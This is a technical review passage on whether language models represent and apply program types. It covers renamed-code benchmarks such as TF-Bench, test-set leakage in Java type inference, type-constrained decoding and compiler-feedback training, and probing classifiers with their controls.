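Most of the models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and the newest are GPT-5 and the Claude 4 models. Because Anthropic's service had performance problems, He and colleagues treat the Claude 4 results with caution. Their software package, *TF-Bench*, can run newer models but doesn't include scores for them, and it is unknown how well 2026 models do on the renamed tasks.

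### Written reasoning and further training

Many recent models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, which He and colleagues call test-time compute. Three of the models let users switch this on and off. To see where it helps, He and colleagues divide the gain on the renamed tasks by the gain on the originals and call the result reasoning effectiveness. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

```
(55.85 − 46.81) / (90.42 − 87.77) = 9.04 / 2.65 = 3.41
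```

They interpret values above 1 as a sign that the extra steps improve reasoning about programs, and values below 1 as a sign of overfitting to familiar material. All three models are above 1. But a model that already solves 88% of the original tasks has little room to improve on them, and this makes the ratio large. Claude's 3.41 comes from about 17 more renamed functions and 5 more originals. The picture changes if one asks instead what share of its earlier errors each model got rid of:

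| Model | Gain on originals | Gain on renamed | Reasoning effectiveness | Share of errors removed, originals | Share of errors removed, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.65 points | 9.04 points | 3.41 | 22% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.32 points | 20.74 points | 3.90 | 24% | 30% |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.21 points | 8.51 points | 1.37 | 32% | 13% |

By this measure, only Gemini improved more on the renamed tasks. Under both measures, written reasoning helped all three models on code without meaningful names. This is evidence that they can follow typing rules to some extent, but a model that writes down its steps can reread them, so it has less need to hold the types in its activations. The scores without written reasoning are therefore more relevant to whether models represent types internally, and these are lower, between 30% and 47% on the renamed tasks.

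He and colleagues also compared models before and after further training on code or mathematics. The three models trained on mathematics all gained more on the renamed tasks than on the originals. One of them, a version of Mistral 7B, gained 7.4 points on the renamed tasks and 2.1 on the originals. The models trained on code had mixed results. A version of Qwen2.5 7B lost 4.8 points on the originals and gained nothing on the renamed tasks, while the largest DeepSeek-V2 gained 42.6 points on the originals and 25.5 on the renamed tasks.

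From this, He and colleagues suggest that training on code encourages models to overfit to names and that training on mathematics encourages deduction. The DeepSeek-V2 result fits this conclusion poorly, since its 25.5-point gain on renamed tasks is the largest in the comparison. The mathematics results also come from only two model families, and the code-trained Qwen models build on a different generation from the mathematics-trained ones.

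 The mathematics results come from only two model families, and the code-trained Qwen models build on a different generation from the mathematics-trained ones.

### Three causes of the drop

Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 65 fewer functions after renaming, but it had not necessarily relied on names to solve those 65. Renaming removes the clues in names, but it also makes it harder to recall answers to famous functions such as `break` and produces strange-looking code such as ``f3 `f4` p``. The two accuracy figures alone don't show how much each effect contributed to the drop.

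He and colleagues provide a partial control by testing each rewrite separately on GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. Replacing type names hurt performance most, followed by function and operator names, while replacing type variables had a much smaller effect. Type variables contain no natural language, so replacing them changes how the code looks without removing any clues. The small effect suggests that slightly unfamiliar code does little harm, although replacing `a` with `t1` is a much milder change than replacing the dot operator with ``f4``.

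Testing models on newly written functions would separate the causes better. If models did much worse on new functions with conventional names, memory was probably helping them on the Prelude. Renaming the new functions would show the effect of names and strangeness without the effect of memory. An experimenter could reduce the strangeness by using ordinary but uninformative names, such as `f`, `g` and `x`, or by including a few solved tasks in the renamed style in the prompt.

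The accuracy that remains after renaming is in some ways more informative than the drop. A model is unlikely to guess a full Haskell signature by luck, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still got 56% right without the original names. Some of those correct answers may still come from shortcuts. In the `break` example, the correct answer is the same as the type of `f2`, so a model could get it right by copying that type. A model might also recognise `span` from the shape of its type and infer which function it has been given.

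### Leaked answers in a Java test

Dong, Xu and colleagues examined memorization directly, on a different task. Java snippets on the web often use a short type name such as `Logger` without stating which library it belongs to. The model has to supply the full name, for instance `java.util.logging.Logger` or `org.slf4j.Logger`, and the methods that the snippet calls help it decide. The model can legitimately rely on memory of what a library contains, since nobody can work that out from typing rules, but not on memory of the test answers.

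The usual test set, StatType-SO, contains 267 snippets and has been public since 2017. Dong, Xu and colleagues searched the open training data of the model StarCoder2 and found the complete set there, with the answers. They then built a new set, ThaliaType, by having a program generator write 300 snippets for the same six libraries. F1 scores fell sharply on the new snippets:

| System | StatType-SO | StatType-SO, renamed | ThaliaType | ThaliaType, renamed |
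|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnR (rule-based) | 93.4% | 93.4% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 81.7% | 76.3% | 27.1% | 30.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.0% | 60.7% | 24.0% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4o | 95.3% | 96.3% | 49.1% | 44.8% |

GPT-4o found 95% of the full names in StatType-SO and 45% in ThaliaType. Leakage explains only part of this gap, because ThaliaType also uses much rarer types. About 37% of its type names occur in fewer than 100 files of a large GitHub collection, compared with 2% in StatType-SO. Dong, Xu and colleagues break the results down by how common each type is, which allows a rough correction. If ThaliaType had the same mix of common and rare types as StatType-SO, GPT-4o would have found about 80% of its names. Rarity accounts for roughly 35 of the 50 points, and leakage and all other differences account for the remaining 15.

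After the same correction, the gap is about 38 points for StarCoder2, which certainly trained on the answers, and 24 points for Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data is not public. StarCoder2's larger gap is what we would expect from leakage, but a comparison of two models is weak evidence.

Renaming hardly affected GPT-4o on StatType-SO but caused a large drop on TF-Bench. The two results are compatible because the script that renamed the Java code in StatType-SO kept the names of library types and methods, which are the main evidence for that task. GPT-4o could evidently do it without the original variable names.

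Dong, Xu and colleagues also combined renaming with splitting expressions into extra steps and adding random Java keywords as comments. On StatType-SO, the combination lowered StarCoder2's score from 81.7% to 67.9% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 73.0% to 51.1%. On ThaliaType, StarCoder2 stayed at about 27% and Llama fell only from 24.0% to 21.6%. The researchers suggest that the changes stopped the models from recognising snippets they had seen in training. But the variables in ThaliaType already have random names, such as `pantsuits` and `fitness`. Renaming them replaces one meaningless word with another, so we would expect a smaller effect even if no answers had leaked into the training data.

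### Names that point the wrong way

An older experiment used misleading names instead of neutral ones. Python allows a program to reassign its built-in functions, and Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, put a line that swaps two of them in front of ordinary functions:

```python
len, print = print, len
def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
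```

After the first line, `print` measures length and `len` prints, so the correct body is `len(print(x))`. The usual `print(len(x))` would now print `x` and then raise a type error, because printing returns `None`, Python's empty value, which has no length.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues prepared 1,000 such tasks from functions on GitHub. For each one, they compared the probabilities that a model gave to the original body and to the correctly swapped body. Every model, including versions of GPT-3 and the code models Codex and CodeGen, gave the original body, which was wrong, the higher probability every time. In some families, the gap was wider for larger models. Chat models, which had to choose between the two versions, did little better. Two Claude models were right in 10% to 18% of cases, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in under 4%.

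Random choice would have given 50%, so the models favored the wrong answer. The obvious explanation is that the familiar meaning of the names misled them, but memorization could have the same effect, because the wrong body is the developer's original text and may have been in the training data. The experiment also covers only one unusual kind of renaming. It tested models from 2023 and earlier, so it doesn't show what current models do.

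### Names as legitimate evidence

All these tests treat reliance on names as a weakness. That is fair in Haskell, but in Python and TypeScript a name may be the only record of which permitted type the programmer intended. The palindrome function was one example, and this is another:

```python
def area(width, height):
    return width * height
```

Python can multiply two numbers or a string and a whole number, so `"ab" * 3` gives `"ababab"`. The typing rules therefore allow `width` to be a string, though its name suggests a number.

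Probability theory gives a way to say how much weight a name deserves. If the name and the rest of the code are independent sources of evidence once the type is known, the probability of a type t is:

```
P(t | code, name) = P(t | code) · P(name | t) / Σ_t′ P(t′ | code) · P(name | t′)
```

Suppose the rest of the code gives the parameter `width` a 40% chance of being an `int`, 40% of being a `float` and 20% of being a `str`. Suppose also that programmers use the name `width` for 1 in 100 of their `int` parameters, 1 in 50 of their `float` parameters and 1 in 10,000 of their `str` parameters. The formula then gives 33% for `int`, 67% for `float` and 0.2% for `str`. Renaming the parameter to `x1` returns the probabilities to 40%, 40% and 20%. Even a perfect predictor would be less accurate after renaming, because renaming removes information about the type.

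In the Haskell tasks, P(t | code) is 1 for the correct type and 0 for all others, so the name cancels out of the formula and a perfect predictor would give the same answer whatever the names are. In Python too, if the code rules out a type, the formula gives that type probability 0 regardless of the name. For example, Python can't multiply dictionaries, so if the code multiplies `width` and a model annotates it as a `dict` because someone renamed it `settings`, the name has overridden a typing rule.

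*OptTyper* (2020) presents a type predictor that optimises "logical and natural constraints" together. The logical constraints come from the typing rules, and the natural ones come from evidence such as names. For a programmer who wants good annotations, using both makes more sense than giving up either.

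## Type errors in generated code and decoding that forbids them

In the tests so far, a model identifies one type at a time, usually in code that someone else wrote. When a model writes a whole program, it has to keep the types consistent throughout without being asked about them. If it writes `const words = text.split(" ")`, `words` is an array of strings. Calling `words.toUpperCase()` thirty lines later is a type error, because arrays have no `toUpperCase` method. A model might name the type of `words` correctly when asked and still write that call.

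Free generation is easier in one respect, because the model chooses the names and functions itself and can keep to patterns common in its training data, which are mostly well typed. A low error rate is therefore as consistent with recalling those patterns as with applying something like the typing rules.

### How common type errors are

*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) examined TypeScript code generated by six models with 2 to 34 billion parameters. On average, 94% of the compilation errors were type-check failures and 6% were syntax errors, such as a missing bracket.

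The 94% is a share of the compilation failures, and most programs compiled. The models wrote 3,816 programs for HumanEval and 2,304 for MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks with tests. Of these, 292 HumanEval programs (7.7%) and 248 MBPP programs (10.8%) didn't compile. Some of those had syntax errors, and the rest, about 6.8% of all HumanEval programs and 10.1% of all MBPP programs, failed the type check.

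"Type error" here covers mistakes such as using a name that doesn't exist, calling a function with too few arguments and failing to return a value on every path. Some of the mistakes look like patterns carried over from related languages. When translating a Python function, Gemma 2 2B wrote `s.split()` without an argument, which Python allows and TypeScript doesn't. CodeLlama 34B passed a number to `parseInt`, which in TypeScript requires a string, although plain JavaScript would run the call. A model that reproduced familiar patterns without following TypeScript's rules would make both mistakes. But Mündler and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common such mistakes are.

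The error rate also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks tokens other than the most probable one. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) ran the same six models at several temperatures. On HumanEval, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.1 cut the share of programs that failed to compile by about half, from 16.7% to 8.2% for Gemma 2 2B and from 14.5% to 7.4% for CodeLlama 34B. This suggests that these models often rank a well-typed continuation highest but sample a different one at the higher temperature. However, programs written at a low temperature are also more conventional, which could make them easier to get right from memory.

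### Allowing only code that can still be completed

Constrained decoding checks each token before adding it to the program. An ordinary type checker can't do this job, because it expects a complete program and would reject almost anything half-written. Mündler and colleagues use a different test. If s is the program so far and t is the proposed token, the rule is:

```
allow t after s  if  s + t + r is a well-typed program for some text r
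```

If t fails the test, the decoder sets its probability to zero, rescales the other probabilities to add up to 1, and samples again, all without changing the model.

The hard part is finding out whether a suitable r exists. Consider this unfinished program, modelled on one of theirs:

```typescript
function isPalindrome(n: number): boolean {
    const reversed: string = n
```

The annotation on `reversed` requires a string, and the expression so far, `n`, is a number. That isn't an error yet, since the expression may continue. The decoder would treat some possible next pieces as follows:

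| Expression so far | Next piece | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `n` | `;` | Reject | The expression would end as a number |
| `n` | `.length` | Reject | Numbers have no `length` |
| `n` | `.toString` | Allow | This is a function that returns a string, so calling it would give the required type |
| `n.toString` | `;` | Reject | The expression would end as a function |
| `n.toString` | `()` | Allow | The expression is now a string |
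| `n.toString()` | `.length` | Allow | This gives a number, but another `.toString()` could turn it back into a string |
| `n.toString()` | `.split("")` | Allow | This gives an array of strings, which `.join("")` could turn into one string |
| `n.toString()` | `;` | Allow | The expression ends as a string |

The decoder works character by character because a token may be only part of a word. For instance, it would allow `.to` as the start of `.toString`.

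To make these decisions, the method searches a graph whose nodes are types and whose edges are operations. For example, accessing `.toString` on a `number` leads to the type of functions that take no arguments and return a string, and calling such a function leads to `string`. The search follows edges until it reaches the required type or runs out of options. It doesn't visit the same type twice, and it skips very complicated types, because some operations can produce ever larger function types and the search would never end.

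Mündler and colleagues prove for a small core language that every prefix the decoder allows can be completed into a well-typed program. However, the decoder also rejects some valid code. Their extension to TypeScript covers only part of the language.

### Fewer compile errors and slightly more correct programs

On HumanEval, type constraints greatly reduced compile failures but raised the share of programs that passed their tests by only one to two and a half points:

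| Model | Fail to compile, unconstrained | Fail to compile, constrained | Pass tests, unconstrained | Pass tests, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.2% | 6.9% | 29.1% | 30.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.1% | 2.0% | 56.6% | 58.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.4% | 0.3% | 69.5% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 4.1% | 0.8% | 68.9% | 71.1% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 13.5% | 4.4% | 41.0% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2.7% | 0.3% | 79.6% | 81.8% |

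Across all six models, compilation failures fell from 292 to 94 on HumanEval and from 248 to 117 on MBPP. Many of the remaining failures were programs that the models never finished writing. In one case, CodeLlama was about to call `.sort` on a number. The decoder steered it to `.toString` instead, and the model kept adding conversions and reversals to the same line.

Across the two benchmarks, constraints made 26 more of Gemma 2 27B's programs compile, and 17 of those also passed their tests. Constraints made 99 more of Gemma 2 2B's programs compile, but the pass rates imply that only about 15 of those passed. A type error was often the only fault in the larger model's programs, while in the smaller model's it usually came with others.

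These gains depend on how Mündler and colleagues ran the comparison. They kept every program that compiled without constraints and used the constrained decoder only for the rest, to imitate a decoder that covers all of TypeScript. Biagiola and colleagues constrained every program and got the opposite result. At temperature 0.1, Qwen2.5 32B passed the HumanEval tests 82.3% of the time without constraints and 72.3% with them. Even its compile rate fell, from 98.1% to 90.9%.

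Much of this happens because the decoder's checker rejects some valid TypeScript. It would have rejected 982 of the 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma 2 2B wrote without constraints. In one of them, the model called a function `isPalindrome` and defined it further down, which TypeScript permits. The checker rejected the call because the name didn't exist yet. Under constraints, the model had already written `is`, so it completed the name as `isNaN`, an existing function that tests for invalid numbers. The resulting program was well typed but gave wrong answers.

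### What the filter reveals about the model

Type-constrained decoding removes type errors both from a model that has learned nothing about types and from one that has learned the rules but applies them unreliably. The fall in errors is therefore not evidence for either account. Gorgone and Carcassi (2026) write in *TypeProbe* that type-constrained decoding assumes models cannot internalise type information, but the method doesn't need that assumption.

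How often the decoder had to intervene is more useful evidence. For Gemma 2 2B on HumanEval, the decoder accepted the model's first proposed token 99.4% of the time. This is weak evidence that the model has nearly mastered the typing rules, because many tokens, such as those inside a comment or a new variable's name, can hardly cause a type error. Some of the rejected tokens were also valid, because the decoder has gaps. A better measure would compare the probabilities the model gives to well-typed and ill-typed tokens, using only positions where a plausible next token is ill typed.

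### Newer models and harder programs

Type errors have become rare on short tasks. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) tests filters learned from a model's own mistakes. Without a filter, Gemma-12B wrote TypeScript that compiled 95.0% of the time. The filters raised the other models' compile rates, but most of those models solved at most two more of the 50 tasks. *Idea First, Code Later* (2026) found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made relatively few compile errors on programming-contest problems, and that their other failures were mainly due to wrong or slow algorithms.

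Results differ for larger programs in stricter languages. Rust has an elaborate type system and tracks which part of a program may use or change each value. In *Unreliable in Practice?*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) collected code that failed to compile from seven small and mid-sized models given the same problems in four languages. They found 23,416 failures in Rust and 6,996 in Java. All the models made basic mistakes such as undeclared variables, missing imports and simple type mismatches.

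In July 2026, Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Compilation*, tested stronger models on translating C libraries into Rust. They measured the share of outputs with at least one compile error, first without feedback, then after the model had received the compiler's messages and revised its code, and finally with additional messages while it was still writing:

| Model | No feedback | Messages after writing | Messages during and after writing |
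|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.8% | 7.5% | 2.6% |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 46.1% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 65.8% | 38.6% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 85.5% | 36.0% | 35.1% |

A single mistake makes the whole output fail, just as one bad annotation does in type prediction, so a failure rate near 50% doesn't mean that these models get half of their types wrong. Type mismatches made up over a third of the errors the compiler reported during writing. Some of the others were violations of Rust's rules on access to values, which aren't about types in the narrow sense.

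Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues get compiler errors while the model is still writing the program. They close its open brackets, fill its gaps with placeholders that fit any type, and run the normal Rust compiler on the result. Unlike a token filter, this method gives the model an explanation of the error, lets it change earlier lines, and works with models whose token probabilities are not public.

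The large improvement after feedback shows that the strong models can usually repair a type conflict once they have a description of it. Repairing a conflict is easier than avoiding one, since the error message gives the location and often both types, and the models had up to 20 attempts.

A second task required library functions that had recently changed. Without feedback, code from Opus 4.8 failed to compile 51.7% of the time and code from GPT 5.3 Codex 65.0%. A model could apply every typing rule correctly and still fail this task, because the type it learned for a function may be out of date. In the rule for function calls, the error would then be in Γ, the list of known types, rather than in the deduction.

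### Training on the checker's verdict

A compiler can also supply a training signal. In reinforcement learning, a model writes programs, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to write programs like those that scored well. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) describes several such systems. CodeRL (2022) penalizes different kinds of failure by different amounts, and PRL-Coder (2025) uses the compiler to score intermediate steps as well. Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback*, proposes rewarding a coding agent according to how each of its actions changes the list of reported errors.

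Most such systems also run tests, so they can't show what type feedback does alone. Biagiola and colleagues provide a cleaner case. They had two models write eight programs for each training task and gave a program 1 point if it passed the constrained decoder's type checker and 0 otherwise. The method they used, GRPO, compares each program's score with the others in its group, so a task where all eight programs pass or all eight fail teaches the model nothing. These are the results without constraints during writing:

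| Model and benchmark | Compiles, before training | Compiles, after | Passes tests, before | Passes tests, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, HumanEval | 91.8% | 97.9% | 35.7% | 32.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, MBPP | 87.1% | 95.1% | 50.4% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, HumanEval | 98.1% | 98.6% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, MBPP | 96.4% | 98.0% | 79.5% | 80.1% |

After training, Gemma's code compiled more often but worked slightly less often. Biagiola and colleagues attribute the decline to the reward, which favours well-typed programs whether or not they solve the task. The training tasks came from the benchmarks (for Gemma, 37 of HumanEval's 159 tasks), so part of the gain in compile rate may be specific to those benchmarks.

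The gain may have come from Gemma keeping types more consistent, but it could also have come from Gemma avoiding the constructions that used to cause errors, which would earn the same reward. For any model trained this way, a low rate of type errors is therefore weaker evidence that the model represents types. One way to check would be to test the model on TF-Bench's renamed Haskell functions before and after training, because there it has to work out the types of functions it didn't write.

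## Training a probe for types and ruling out shortcuts

A low rate of type errors can have more than one cause, so researchers also run the model on many programs and train a probe to predict types from its activations. High accuracy is easy to get this way, but it is hard to find out what produced it.

### Labels, positions and layers

The classifier needs examples with known types. Take this function:

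```python
def last_word(text: str):
    parts = text.split()
    n = len(parts)
    return parts[n - 1]
```

A type checker can use the `str` annotation on `text` to work out that `parts` is a `list[str]` and `n` is an `int`. The researcher records these labels, then deletes the annotation before showing the code to the model, because otherwise the probe could succeed by picking up the written word `str`. But deleting the annotation can also leave the types ambiguous. Here, `text` could then be a byte string, which also has a `split` method. The alternative is to generate programs with a script, as Gorgone and Carcassi did, so that the types are known in advance and the remaining code still determines them, although such programs look less like real code.

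The next choice is which token's vector to use. When a left-to-right model reaches `text` in the second line, it hasn't yet processed `.split`. To probe for the type of `parts`, it's better to use the vector for `parts` in `len(parts)`, because by then the model has processed the line that defines it. Models such as BERT don't have this restriction because they use the text on both sides of a token. If the tokenizer splits a name into several pieces, researchers can average their vectors.

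Researchers usually train a separate probe on each layer because they don't know beforehand which layer carries the information most clearly. In a model with 32 layers, reporting only the best of the 32 test scores would inflate the result, since that score would be partly luck. Troshin and Chirkova (2022), in *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes*, avoided this by choosing the layer on one quarter of their data and averaging the results over the other three quarters.

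### The linear classifier

If h is the vector at the chosen token, a linear probe gives each type t this probability:

```
P(t | h) = exp(a_t · h + b_t) / Σ_t′ exp(a_t′ · h + b_t′)
```

For each type t, the probe learns a weight vector a_t and a number b_t. The type's score uses the product a_t · h, which multiplies each entry of h by the matching weight in a_t and adds up the results. Training adjusts a_t and b_t to raise the probability of the correct types, without changing the model. With eight types and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the probe has 32,776 adjustable values.

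Researchers prefer linear probes because a more powerful classifier might work out the types itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the vectors preserve everything in the input, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough data can learn any task from them.

The training and test examples should come from different programs. If one occurrence of `parts` is in the training set and another from the same function is in the test set, the probe can recognise the function and repeat the label. Public code contains many near-duplicate programs, which also have to go in the same set. The researcher should either balance the types or compare the probe with a baseline that always predicts the most common type.

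### Random labels and selectivity

A probe might score well by memorising which label goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang designed a control for this, using ELMo, a language model from 2018, and the task of tagging words as nouns, verbs and so on. They gave every distinct word one of the 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones:

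| Vectors | Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The probe with a hidden layer gains 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence of what ELMo represents. The probe also made errors that suggest a shortcut, such as often tagging singular names ending in "s", like "Dataproducts", as plural. A type probe could make a similar mistake by treating every variable with a plural name as a list.

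In code, the same control would give each identifier a random type, so that every `count` might be a `list[str]` and every `name` a `float`. Each name needs to keep its label, because otherwise the control can stay at chance, and selectivity is then just accuracy minus chance. This happens in *Refit the Probe* (2026), which shuffles labels across whole sequences and whose control probes average between 49.8% and 50.2% on a task with two answers. It also happens in the work of Gorgone and Carcassi, who give each occurrence its own random label.

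Selectivity for types could be high even if the probe relied only on variable names. Suppose the training programs contain `num_users` and `num_files`, both integers, and a test program contains `num_pages`. The probe can predict `int` from the shared prefix, but it can't predict random labels this way because they follow no pattern from one name to the next. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as the standard baseline and takes a high value to mean that the vectors encode the property.

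The measure has other problems. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own probe reached 74.48% on random tags, and questioned whether success on random labels is due to the probe alone. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that the control suits properties of single words and is harder to apply to whole sentences. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) develops an alternative, which measures how compactly one can transmit the correct labels to someone who already has the vectors. This counts the probe's complexity as well as its errors.

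### Untrained models, names and renaming

An untrained model has the same structure as the real one but random weights. It has learned nothing about code, yet its vectors still contain information about each token and its neighbours that a probe can use. In the table above, the untrained network came within a point of ELMo's first layer and almost matched the second, although it did receive ELMo's trained word vectors as input. If a type probe does as well on an untrained model as on the trained one, its accuracy is no evidence that training taught the model about types.

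A classifier that receives only the identifier shows how accurately types can be predicted from names alone. This control is necessary because names and types are correlated, and a probe can appear to detect a concept that the vectors don't contain if it is correlated with a feature that they do. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) tested probes on vectors from which a concept was missing. Accuracy was about 50%, the level expected by chance, when the concept was unrelated to the feature that the vectors did contain, and it rose as the correlation between the two increased.

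Another classifier can take the surrounding tokens as input, for instance as counts of how often each appears. This catches clues outside the name, such as a nearby `split` or a number in quotation marks. The classifier has to be simple, since a large network trained on the raw tokens might learn typing rules itself.

The random-label control can also be adapted to variable names. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that have a known shortcut, position in the sequence, and trains its control probes on real labels shuffled among the states at the same position. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases. For types, one would shuffle the labels among variables with the same name. If `data` is a list in 60% of programs and a dictionary in 40%, the shuffled labels keep those proportions but no longer depend on the surrounding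 code. Any lead the real probe has over this control then comes from something other than the name.

Finally, the researcher can test the probe on consistently renamed programs to see whether it relied on names. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) reports a similar test in natural language, in which probes for the gender and number of nouns became less accurate in every setting on sentences altered to change those properties. The researcher should also train a new probe on the renamed programs, to see whether type information is available without the original names. If the original probe fell to 40% accuracy but a new one reached 85%, the first result alone would wrongly suggest that the type information was missing.

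### A worked example: 90% against 80%

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 variables, divided equally among eight types. Guessing gets 12.5% right, a names-only classifier gets 80% and the probe gets 90%.

The probe is 77.5 points above chance, but names alone account for 67.5 of those. Its 10-point lead over the names-only classifier is too large to be luck if the variables come from many different programs. The names-only classifier got 200 of the 1,000 variables wrong. The probe got 900 right, so even if it was right on all of the other 800, it must have used the vectors to get at least 100 of these 200 right.

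It doesn't follow that the model worked out those 100 types from the code. The model has seen far more names than the small classifier and may know that `cert` usually refers to a file, which the classifier never had a chance to learn. Or the vector may carry a trace of a nearby token. Further tests could separate these possibilities:

| Further result | What one could conclude |
|---|---|
| A simple classifier on the surrounding tokens scores 89% | Nearby words explain nearly all of the lead |
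| A probe on an untrained model scores 88% | Training contributed little that this task can detect |
| After neutral renaming, names-only falls to 12.5% and a new probe scores 88% | Most of the information is available without names |
| After neutral renaming, a new probe scores 20% | The original result depended almost entirely on names |

The result in the third row would be good evidence that the vectors contain type information, provided that the classifier on surrounding tokens also did badly. It would not show whether the model combines types as the rules require.

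### The first probes of code models

The early studies of code models had few of these controls, and their tasks were only loosely about types. *What do pre-trained code models know about code?* (Karmakar and Robbes, 2021) compared BERT, trained on English text, with CodeBERT, CodeBERTa and GraphCodeBERT, three related models trained on code. GraphCodeBERT also learned from data flow, the paths that values take through a program. For the study's one task on types, the researchers misspelled the name of a basic type in half of the Java methods by swapping neighbouring letters, and the probe had to identify which methods contained a misspelling.

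GraphCodeBERT reached 97.20%, CodeBERT 93.85%, CodeBERTa 90.10% and BERT 86.85%, against 50% for guessing. Karmakar and Robbes counted the task as a test of semantics, but a probe could solve it with a list of correctly spelled types, without identifying the type of any variable. BERT's strong result fits that explanation, since a model of English should also notice unusual spellings. BERT was a useful comparison, but the study had no random-label task, untrained model, classifier on names or raw tokens, or test after renaming.

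Troshin and Chirkova broadened the range in 2022, with eight tasks and five code models (CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, PLBART, CodeT5 and CodeGPT2) as well as BERT. None of the tasks asks for a type, but four bear on the meaning of code:

| Task | CodeT5 error | PLBART error |
|---|---|---|
| Is this variable declared at the point where the code uses it? | 1.4% | 4.2% |
| Does a value flow between these two tokens, and how? | 16.1% | 16.7% |
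| Has someone put the wrong variable here? | 4.6% | 8.0% |
| Does this program solve the problem correctly? | 22.8% | 23.9% |

The first two tasks test for information that a type checker needs, namely which variables are in its record Γ and when one variable receives another's value. But the 1.4% error rate is less impressive given that always answering "declared" would be wrong only about 10% of the time. On the last task, the models did barely better than a classifier that counted the tokens in each program.

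The 2021 study lacked a control like that token-counting classifier, which Troshin and Chirkova used on only some tasks. They also replaced identifiers with `var1`, `var2` and so on for PLBART and BERT, which had little effect except on the task of guessing a variable's name. They had no random-label task or model with random weights.

Karmakar and Robbes added harder tasks in *INSPECT* (2023), which tests eight code models on 15 tasks. Spotting misspelled types was again easy, with a best score of 95.9%. In another task, which replaced a keyword with one of the same category, such as `double` with `int`, the best code model scored 65.0%. BERT scored 61.5%, ahead of five of the eight code models. Even a perfect type checker would miss some of these changes, because the altered program can still be well typed. *INSPECT* also has a task on kinds of keywords where the training and test sets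 contain different keywords, so a probe can't succeed by memorising each one. Karmakar and Robbes acknowledge that their 2021 syntax task didn't test for memorisation.

*AST-Probe* (Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues, 2022) extended probing to whole programs by recovering complete syntax trees from the vectors of five models. A syntax tree shows how the parts of a program fit together but not what types they have. *TypeProbe* (July 2026) probes for the types themselves and tests its probes on misleading names.

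### Information that is readable but unused

Even if a probe passes every control, the model may not use the information the probe finds. For example, if a program defines `n = 30328`, the vector at a later token may record that `n` came from a string of digits, and the probe can learn that digits mean `int`. The probe would then be inferring the type from the digits, which the model itself may never do.

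Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it didn't help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' vectors. But Belinkov also cites work by Lovering and colleagues, who found that models for which a property was easier to extract tended to make predictions consistent with it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which can then be tested with experiments that change the activations.

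In the `last_word` example, an experimenter could shift the vector at `parts` from the pattern for `list[str]` to the pattern for `str`, let the model continue, and compare the result with that of a random shift of the same size. If the model uses the pattern, it should be more likely to continue `parts.` with `upper`, a string method, than with `append`, a list method. If nothing changes, the probe may have found information that the model doesn't use, or the model may have recovered the original type from the earlier tokens `text.split()`, which the experimenter left unchanged.

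## Probes that transfer between Java and untyped Python

In *TypeProbe*, Gorgone and Carcassi trained probes to identify types in Java and Python. Java makes programmers declare types and Python doesn't, so a probe trained on Python without annotations has no written type names to learn from. If it also works on Java, it has probably found something that the model represents about types in both languages. The experiment also tests whether the model then chooses the function that accepts a value of that type, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

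### Three versions of the same programs

Gorgone and Carcassi used a script to write 90,000 programs, each in three versions: Java, Python with type annotations and Python without them. The programs range from one-line functions to code with conditionals and loops. The script picks new variable names and values for each version, so a probe can't transfer between versions by memorising them. There are eight types: `int`, `float`, `str`, `bool` and lists of each.

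Every program contains a call in which part of the function's name is missing. In this Python example from the study, `?` marks the gap, and the comments are explanations that the models didn't see:

```python
def f_a(x):
    return x + 1       # works if x is a number

def f_b(xs):
    return len(xs)     # works if xs has a length

n = 30328
y = f_?(n)
```

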